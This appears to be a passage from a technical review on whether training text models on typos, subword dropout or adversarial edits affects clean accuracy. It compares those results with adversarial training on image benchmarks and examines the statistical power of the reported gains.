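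When Piedboeuf and Langlais had no validation data and drew the number of epochs at random, the copies did raise the average, from 47.9 to 49.6, and word edits raised it to 49.1. This supports their view that such gains come from more training. None of their methods changed letters inside words, so the result applies to typos only by analogy, but it shows how easily harmless noise can look helpful when the baseline run is short.

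### Several segmentations of one word

Many subword tokenizers use byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, following a fixed list of merges, so it always splits a given word the same way. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) randomly skips merges during training, usually with a probability of 10% each, so a word is sometimes split into smaller pieces. At test time, it skips none.

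BPE-dropout changes how words are split into pieces but not how they are spelled, so it can't merge two words or keep the model from seeing correct spellings. It may still prepare a model for typos, since a misspelled word is also split into small pieces.

Provilkov and colleagues tested it on twelve translation directions, and clean BLEU rose in all of them, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The average gain was 1.6 on the corpora with 133,000 to 232,000 sentence pairs and 0.8 on those with 2 to 4.5 million. They also trained English–French models on subsets of one large corpus:

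| Sentence pairs | Clean BLEU, ordinary BPE | Dropout in the English source | Dropout in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 26.94 | 27.98 | 28.40 |
| 500,000 | 29.28 | 30.12 | 29.89 |
| 1 million | 30.53 | 31.09 | 31.23 |
| 4 million | 33.38 | 33.89 | 33.85 |
| 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | 33.66 |

The gain shrinks with more training data, as one would expect from a regularizer. With 16 million pairs, dropout in both languages lowered BLEU by 0.7. At high dropout rates, the training text consisted almost entirely of single characters, and the models couldn't translate ordinary text at all. This loss resembles the one Belinkov and Bisk measured when their training data contained almost no correct spellings.

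The gains were larger on test sentences with a typo in about 10% of the words. BLEU rose by 1.7 for the model trained on 16 million pairs with dropout in the source, although that training included no misspellings.

In all twelve directions, the models with dropout trained for more batches than their baselines, from 7% more to over two and a half times as many. Provilkov and colleagues trained each model until it converged, so the baselines probably had little left to gain from longer training. The 16-million-pair experiment is a cleaner check because the baseline and the model with dropout in the source both trained for 345,000 batches, and the model with dropout still scored 0.45 BLEU higher.

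Later studies mostly confirm the gain for small datasets. In *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024) averaged three runs per model and measured gains of 0.93 BLEU for English–German and 0.42 for English–Romanian. They also found that BPE-dropout produces little variety. It split "tokenization" into "to", "ken" and "ization" 97.77% of the time. When they instead gave all possible splits equal probability for a quarter of the words, BLEU rose by a further 0.79 and 0.15. This suggests that variety itself helps, though they ran no significance tests. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) reports gains from applying dropout to WordPiece, BERT's tokenizer.

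For language models, the evidence is more mixed. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 50-million-parameter model while randomly splitting some tokens into two smaller ones. Its scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall, and after fine-tuning it answered questions about letters, such as which word contains the most n's, almost perfectly. Kojima and colleagues found the same kind of splitting harmful, but they started from an already trained model, and their ordinary training was unstable even on clean text.

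Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, compared adding dropout at different stages of training. They pretrained BERT models in six languages on 100 megabytes to about a gigabyte of text and fine-tuned each ten times per task. Using dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning usually gave the best scores, with the largest gains where text was scarce. Using it only in fine-tuning could lower scores below those of ordinary tokenization when the fine-tuning set was small. Visser and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on fixed splits needs many examples to adjust to new ones.

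If the same holds for typos, noise is least safe in a common setting, where a model pretrained on clean text is fine-tuned on a small noisy dataset. Bishop's analysis would suggest the opposite, since a penalty on slopes should help most when there is little data.

### Typos in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) tested typos directly in that setting. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on clean text and on text with typos. The tasks were judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews, answering questions about a passage and translating from English to French. The training sets had 10,000 to 20,000 examples, and each task's models were all tested on the same 1,000 clean items.

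Typos affected 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. These percentages appear to count training examples, because each corrupted example has typos in only about 10% of its words. If so, 2% to 4% of all training words had typos, far below the 40% in Karpukhin and colleagues' recipe. The table gives the score after clean training and how it changed after training with typos.

| Task and score | Model | Clean training | 20% typos | 30% typos | 40% typos |
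|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | GPT-2 | 91.33 | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.42 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.41 | −0.20 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.12 | −0.12 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Questions, F1 | GPT-2 | 35.51 | −0.23 | −0.58 | +8.46 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.00 | +2.01 | +1.63 | +1.62 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.72 | +1.19 | +0.40 | −2.01 |
| Translation, BLEU | GPT-2 | 5.08 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.80 | +0.45 | +0.58 | −0.32 |
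| | Llama-2 | 51.95 | +1.16 | −0.23 | +0.09 |

Only 12 of the 27 scores are above the clean baseline, although typos mostly improved performance according to the paper. Six of the 12 are in question answering, where the largest gain is hard to believe. GPT-2 scored 43.97 with 40% typos, compared with 35.28 and 34.93 with fewer. If someone swapped the first two digits, the true score would be 34.97, which fits the rest of the row and would leave 11 scores above the baseline.

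Qwen2's gains in question answering look more consistent, because all three are between 1.6 and 2.0 points. But the three models trained on grammatical errors also scored between 70.5 and 70.7, so six models trained on different noise all scored near 70, while the single clean model scored 68. Light noise of any kind may help this model by about the same amount. Or the clean run may have scored low by chance, which would make every gain measured against it false. Repeating the clean run a few times would show which explanation is right.

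The experiment did not repeat its runs with typos. The only noisy condition with extra random seeds was Llama-2 on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. With three new seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 85.1% in the main experiment. In the main experiment, Llama-2 scored 95.1% with 30% of the labels flipped, a point higher than with correct labels, and 91.6% with only 20% flipped. Wrong labels are very unlikely to improve a model, so chance in training alone can produce differences of a point or more when the data are this noisy.

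Accuracy varies less with clean training. Llama-2's clean accuracy with the three new seeds was 94.5%, 94.5% and 94.0%. Even this half-point range is wider than any of the nine changes that typos caused in sentiment accuracy. The sentiment scores are also puzzling because they have two decimal places, although accuracy on 1,000 reviews can only change in steps of 0.1 points.

### How small a change a test set can show

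A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it would be different on another sample of the same size. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ test sentences, the typical size of this variation is the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Kojima et al. and Abad Rocamora et al. used the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences. On a set of that size, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of 0.8 points, and a change of 0.3 points is about three sentences.

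To compare two models, one needs to know the smallest true difference that a test would usually detect. The standard formula, which *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) applies to approval decisions, is

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For SST-2 at 94% accuracy, the smallest difference the test can detect at these settings is 3.2 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 98,000 sentences for each model.

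This formula assumes that each model is tested on different sentences. Usually both models label the same ones, so a paired test can compare them sentence by sentence. Sentences that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets a remaining sentence right.

If noise training corrects 14 sentences and causes errors on 11 others, the model gets three more sentences right, but 25 tosses of a fair coin often split 14 to 11. When the two models differ on 25 sentences, the split must be 18 to 7 or wider to be significant at the 5% level, which is a change of at least 1.3 points. A three-sentence change can never be significant at that level, because even if the new model corrects three sentences and breaks none, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 25%. The smallest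 change that can be significant is six sentences corrected and none broken, or 0.7 points.

The same rule applies to the sentiment results for the three language models. The largest change is 0.42 points, or about four of the 1,000 reviews, so none of the changes could be significant in a paired test.

BLEU doesn't mark individual sentences as right or wrong, so researchers usually compare systems by bootstrapping. They draw thousands of random samples from the test sentences and check how often the better system stays ahead, as Provilkov and colleagues did. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 BLEU. Belinkov and Bisk's test sets are smaller, so differences well below one point will usually go undetected in them.

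### Repeated runs and equal training

A paired test on two finished models can show that one is better on this kind of sentence, but not that noise caused the difference, because a new seed might reverse it. Testing the training method requires training several models of each kind and comparing their averages. The three clean Llama-2 runs have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability takes about 15 runs of each kind. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and some methods vary far more. The five adversarially trained models of Abad Rocamora and colleagues had a spread of 1.34 points.

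Trying several noise levels and reporting only the best one creates another false gain. If three noise levels have the same true effect, the best measured result will be on average 0.85 standard deviations above it. Researchers should choose the level on validation data and report its score on separate test data, or report the results for every level.

The baseline also needs as much training as the noisy model. The simplest way to ensure this is to give it the same number of updates on plain copies of the clean text, as Piedboeuf and Langlais did. But equal training length can put the noisy model at a disadvantage, since Reed and colleagues found that noise training needs more presentations. A thorough comparison would therefore also train both models until their clean validation scores stop improving, and tune them equally. The experiment on the three language models kept the amount of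 training equal, because noise replaced part of the data instead of adding to it and the settings for each model and task were the same. Its remaining problem is that the runs were not repeated.

### Which gains and small losses hold up

The gains from BPE-dropout are the best supported. Provilkov and colleagues found them in all twelve translation directions, Cognetta and colleagues found them in repeated runs, and they also appear in the comparison with equal training length. The gains are reliable for corpora of up to a few million sentence pairs, but they are not evidence that training on typos raises clean accuracy, because BPE-dropout never changes a letter.

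Training on character edits most plausibly raised clean accuracy in the news classifier of Ebrahimi and colleagues, which made about 581 errors on 7,600 articles after adversarial training and 629 after normal training. The difference would be significant in a paired test if the two models shared more than about 320 of their errors, which is likely for two versions of the same network. It is unknown whether a second pair of training runs would show the same gain, although adversarial examples have also raised clean accuracy in image recognition.

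Training search models on misspelled queries probably doesn't lower their accuracy on clean queries, but the results don't prove a gain. Almost all of the BERT and CharacterBERT models trained this way matched or beat their clean-trained counterparts on clean queries. That would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they shared only four clean-trained models, and one that scored low by chance would make every model compared with it look better.

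The other reported gains are too small or rest on too few cases to be convincing. Kojima and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose on six of ten tests and fell on two, which could easily happen by chance. Karpukhin and colleagues' gain on French is well below one BLEU point, and Xu and colleagues' gain on personification depends on a handful of sentences.

By the same standard, many small losses also cannot be distinguished from zero on test sets of this size. These include Karpukhin and colleagues' drops for German and Czech, and the losses in sentiment accuracy in the table for the three language models. Srivastava and Chiang's result is firmer evidence of a loss near zero because they averaged five training runs per setting.

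Some small losses would be easy to dismiss as chance in a single comparison but are more convincing because they form a pattern. In the Coptic–French experiment, the COMET scores of both models fell almost steadily as the share of noisy verses rose. If noise had no effect, a model's five scores would fall in order, with at most one neighbouring pair reversed, only about 4% of the time, yet both models showed this pattern. The drop that Jones and colleagues measured after adding random typos is also hard to attribute to chance, since accuracy fell on all six of their tasks. However, the extra copies in the training set may explain part of that loss, as with the Romanian news articles of Srivastava and Chiang.

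## Comparison with adversarial training on images

The belief that robustness lowers clean accuracy comes mainly from image recognition, where the losses are too large to be chance. On the best-known benchmark, early adversarially trained networks lost 8 to 10 points of clean accuracy, whereas text models trained on random typos usually lose less than one point if the training data keeps enough correct spellings. The comparison is partly unfair because the image models were trained on worst-case changes and the text models on random noise.

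### Clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and has 10,000 test images. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker may usually change every number by up to 8. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark with a thousand classes, the usual limit is 4.

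Within this limit, the standard attack repeats a simple step:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+a\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big).$$

Each colour value moves by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The operation $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 and always has a positive gradient rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and stays there.

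Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on every training image. Their network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a difference of 790 errors on the test set. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the images correctly under a 20-step attack. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their TRADES objective, while clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 84.9%.

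Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight $\beta$ of the robustness term, which was not done in the BERT experiment with TRADES. They used a smaller network for these runs, so the scores are lower.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, varying $\beta$ over the whole range changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, probably because the task is easier.

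Later networks lose less clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on 500 million images, seven-eighths of them made by generative models. It reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared published scores of normally trained networks with the scores of 186 models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The newest entries date from 2024.

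| Benchmark and limit | Models | Average cost in points | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per colour value | 98 | 7.6 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 3.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per colour value | 38 | 17.5 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

The average cost is measured against a normally trained network of the same architecture or, in about half of the cases, a related one. Counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 figure from 17.5 to 14.0 and barely changes the other three. The published scores also come from different training recipes, so they are less exact baselines than the matched runs in some text studies.

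The drop in clean accuracy for the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model is uncertain because, according to Bunzel, nobody has published that architecture's clean accuracy after normal training. A smaller network of the same family scores 96.0% and the best network of any kind scores 99.5%, so the drop is probably between 2 and 6 points. That is less than in 2017, but it would not count as zero in any text study.

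### Random and worst-case training side by side

Zhang and colleagues' comparisons also include an image method similar to random-noise training on text. It adds random noise to each image and penalizes any change in the prediction, much like the stability penalty of Namysl and colleagues. The resulting network's clean accuracy was 94.6%. If it had the same architecture as the normal network in the study, the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

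The next table compares this result with the text studies. It gives the drop in clean accuracy in points, with gains as negative numbers, and leaves out translation because BLEU uses a different scale.

| Training | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 0.1 (Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews); 0.3 (Ebrahimi and colleagues, news topics) | 0.7 (Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10) |
| Worst-case changes | 0.7 (Pruthi and colleagues); −0.6 (Ebrahimi and colleagues); at most about 5.2 (Abad Rocamora and colleagues, film reviews) | 7.9 (Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10); 10.4 (Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10) |

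The claim that training on altered inputs lowers clean accuracy for images but not for text compares adversarial training on images with random corruption of text. When both are trained on random corruption, the difference almost disappears, because clean accuracy falls little for either. Random corruption also protects neither against an attacker. The network trained on random image noise kept 0.15% accuracy under attack, and the news classifier trained on random letter replacements kept 4.0%.

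A gap remains in the lower row, but the text models there also gained less robustness.

| Adversarial training | Attack in the test | Robust accuracy, before and after | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues, film reviews | one edit | 45.8 → 47.0 | 0.7 |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, news topics | several letter replacements | 1.7 → 28.3 | −0.6 |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, film reviews | one edit | 33 → 69 | at most about 5.2 |
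| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | near 0 → 45.8 | 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 per colour value | near 0 → 56.6 | 10.4 |

On CIFAR-10, models gained between 5 and 6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy they lost. In the experiment of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the gain was about 7 points, or more if their baseline inflated the loss. These rates are only roughly comparable, because changing one letter is not equivalent to changing 3,072 colour values. Still, the text model that gained the most robustness lost clean accuracy at a rate of the same order as the image models. The model of Pruthi and colleagues lost little clean accuracy and gained little robustness. Only the news classifier breaks the pattern, because it became much more robust and slightly more accurate on clean text.

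### Weak cues that an attacker can reverse

Image researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss of clean accuracy, and each leads to a prediction about text. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that, in a simple setting, no model can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. They attribute the conflict to the features that models learn.

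Their construction, shown here with round numbers, has two kinds of features. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class in 95% of examples and its opposite in the rest. A hundred weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean is 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. Each weak feature predicts the class poorly on its own, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

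An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.6 can move the average of the weak features from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the model that relied on that average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because 1 − 0.6 is still positive. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

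No model can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, an ordinary example keeps its own strong feature but has the weak features of the other class, so it looks exactly like a clean example from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the clean data, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked ordinary examples, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. This is the merging argument for words, applied to patterns of features.

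Typos fit the construction badly. An attacker with one edit can spoil only one cue in a review, which is like shifting a single weak feature in the construction and moving the average by 0.006. An attacker who may edit every word can reach all the cues, but the original word is usually still recognizable, so a misspelling weakens the cue without reversing it. The adversarially trained translation models, which saw an edit in every word, lost only 0.4 BLEU on average when they also trained on clean sentences.

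Replacing whole words is closer to an image attack than changing single letters is, because the new word can be evidence for the other class. If weak cues explain the loss of clean accuracy, training against word substitutions should reduce it more than training against letter changes. BERT lost 11.5 points when trained against token substitutions and 5.2 when trained against single-letter changes.

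### Film reviews and news under word substitution

The same attack can also affect two datasets differently. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) trained a convolutional and a recurrent network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and AG's News articles into four topics. Both networks started from pretrained word vectors, but neither was a pretrained language model.

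Their attack replaces words with synonyms until the prediction changes. It starts with the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the right class and looks up that word's synonyms in a dictionary database. The network turns each version of the text into a vector, and the attack computes the nearest point at which the prediction would change. It keeps the synonym that moves the vector farthest towards that point, then goes on to the next word. In one review, changing "tedious" to "wordy" lowered the network's confidence that the review was negative from 99.4% to 40.2%.

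Meng and Wattenhofer adversarially trained their networks by fine-tuning the already trained models on the original texts and on attacked versions that had fooled the current network, with new attacks in every epoch. Clean accuracy fell gradually on IMDB, but they found no such decline on AG's News. They give the clean scores after adversarial training only in a chart, so the size of the IMDB drop is uncertain.

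| | IMDB | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 25,000 | 120,000 |
| Average length in words | 258 | 43 |
| Clean accuracy before adversarial training | 85.7 and 88.5 | 91.2 and 92.2 |
| Share of words that the attack replaces | about 3% | 15% to 16% |
| Human accuracy, original and attacked texts | 92% and 90% | 90% and 81% |
| Clean accuracy during adversarial training | falls | no clear fall |

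The attack replaced roughly six to eight words per text in both datasets. AG's News showed no visible loss in clean accuracy, even though a larger share of its text changed and people misjudged more of its attacked articles. If mislabelled training examples had caused the loss on the other dataset, AG's News should have lost more. The evidence on mislabelling is limited, because people judged only 100 attacked texts from each dataset.

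Two other explanations fit better. AG's News has almost five times as many training texts, so the result is consistent with the view that robustness needs more data. Topics may also depend on a few strong cues, such as the name of a team or a company, whereas the sentiment of a long review depends on many weak ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier, trained with letter replacements, also lost no clean accuracy, while the largest loss from character edits was on film reviews. Neither study separates the effect of the amount of data from that of the kind of task. A simple way to do so would be to cut AG's News down to 25,000 articles.

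### More data and labels from a normal model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) argues that a model needs more examples to be robust on new inputs than to be accurate on them. A training set that is large enough for normal training may therefore be too small for adversarial training. Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million images and reached a much higher clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues, but they also used a larger network and a different training recipe.

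Extra images need labels, and a normally trained model can provide them. This is the approach of robust self-training in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). For an extra input $u$, the version based on TRADES adds the loss

$$L(\theta,u,\hat y)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid u')\,\|\,P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid u)\big),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters of the normal model, $\hat y$ is that model's answer on $u$, and $u'$ is the attacked version of $u$. The first term teaches the new model to agree with the normal one on clean inputs. The second teaches it to give the normal model's clean prediction even when the input is under attack.

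The distribution matching of Kojima and colleagues is almost the same idea, with random typos in place of the attack, and it barely changed clean accuracy. None of the text studies here combined it with worst-case character edits, which would directly test whether the method keeps its advantage when the noise is adversarial.

Evidence from text data alone is limited. In the adversarial translation experiment, the Czech model had the smallest corpus and the largest loss, but the French model lost more than the German one despite having a larger corpus.

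### Classes that are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* disputes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the images. Its measurements suggest that images from different classes are so rarely close together that the test sets contain no such pairs. Its theorem implies that some classifier is both accurate and robust on these images, and the paper concludes that the tradeoff is "not intrinsic". Accuracy would then be lost because training methods fail to find that classifier.

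Film reviews with opposite verdicts are probably well separated too, so merging can't explain much of the accuracy loss on them when the attacker can make only one edit.

An adversarial attack can alter an image so that its original label no longer fits. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the team's best network. By their criteria, this had happened to 727 of them. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that people now took for a different animal. Assuming that people would also correctly label the images the network got right, the team estimated that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. That is close to the limit their scaling formulas predict for networks with unlimited data and computation.

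Such images limit robust accuracy. They don't by themselves lower clean accuracy, because the originals are still clear and far from one another. They could lower it if similar images appear during training, as preliminary results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest, since the network would then learn to label a picture of one animal as another. The token substitutions that turned "charming" into "dangerous" have the same defect, and training on them lowered BERT's clean accuracy about as much as TRADES lowered the image network's. A single typo usually leaves the text readable, so in this respect an attack that changes whole words is a fairer comparison with the image attack.

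### When adversarial images raise clean accuracy

Adversarial training has also improved image recognition. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that the loss in clean accuracy comes from mixing clean and attacked images, which differ systematically. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network by the mean and variance of the current batch. If a batch contains both kinds of image, these statistics don't match either one.

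AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all other weights. Each training step generates an adversarial batch from the clean batch, passes each through the network with its own normalization layers, and adds the two losses. At test time, the network uses only the normalization layers for clean images. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for four sizes of one architecture.

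| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Change with ordinary adversarial training | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Change with AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Both rows of changes come from training on clean and attacked images together, so including clean images was not enough to prevent the loss, but separate normalization did prevent it. Separate normalization can't be the full explanation, though, because ordinary adversarial training also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in another family, from 84.5% to 85.1%, while AdvProp raised it to 85.2%.

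Text research lacks a size comparison like the one in this table, which covers one architecture at several sizes, each with a normally trained counterpart. The accuracy lost to ordinary adversarial training roughly halves from the smallest ResNet to the largest, as the capacity explanation predicts. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label, although it could learn the task from clean images. With AdvProp, the smallest EfficientNet did best when the attack could change each colour value by at most 1 (77.6% accuracy), and the largest did best when the limit was 4 (85.2%).

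Xie and colleagues tried several attack strengths and reported the best one for each network, which makes the smaller gains look larger. This hardly matters for EfficientNet-B7, since all four strengths beat normal training by at least half a point. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that the method greatly increases the computation needed for training, and that cutting the five-step version to 15 epochs lowered accuracy to 66.8%. Xie and colleagues also aimed for clean accuracy and tested their networks on blurred, stylized and naturally difficult images, not under a worst-case attack. Their result shows that training on adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy, but not that a model can become highly robust without losing any.

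Xie and colleagues also ran an experiment that has no equivalent for typos, training first on attacked images only and then on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3 scored 78.2% when all its training images were attacked, 3.5 points below normal training. Ending with clean images brought it within 0.2 points of normal training, and EfficientNet-B7 finished 0.3 points above its normally trained version. This supports the guess that ending with clean text would protect clean accuracy, though they warn that the last stage may overwrite part of what the network learned from the attacked images.

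Transformers, the architecture of BERT and most current language models, normalize each token's vector on its own, so they never mix statistics between clean and edited texts. That may be one reason text models tolerate a mixture of both so well. This explanation cannot account for the results of the older character models, and no experiment here has tested it on text.

### Differences that remain

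Even when the kind of training is matched, images and text differ in how much an attacker may change. For images, researchers can choose the limit freely, and the loss of clean accuracy depends on their choice. In Bunzel's averages, the weaker limit on the total change more than halves the loss on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues gained accuracy with limits of 1 to 4, and they attribute part of the losses in earlier work to a limit of 16. For text, the smallest possible change is one edit, which may be harmless in a long article but decisive in a three-word review.

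The allowed changes to text are also far fewer and more concentrated than those to images. A short sentence has only a few thousand variants within one edit, few enough to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 photograph can have up to $17^{3072}$ variants, a number of about 3,780 digits, if each color value can change by at most 8 in either direction. Because a character edit makes a large change in one place, a text model can rely on the words left unchanged or learn which misspellings belong to which word. An image attacker changes every pixel slightly, so an image model has no unchanged region to rely on.

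Attacks on text often miss the most harmful edit, so a text model may also keep its clean accuracy because its training examples are milder. For short texts, an attack limited to one edit can test every possible edit, which would remove this doubt.

A pretrained BERT trained with TRADES lost more clean accuracy than character models trained from random initialization, although pretraining might be expected to give text an advantage over images, since BERT has already learned from far more clean text than any task supplies. The objective, task and tokenizer also differed, so the effect of pretraining is still unclear. Training one text classifier with TRADES from random initialization and again from pretrained weights, with a matched clean run for each, would settle the question with less compute than another comparison with images.
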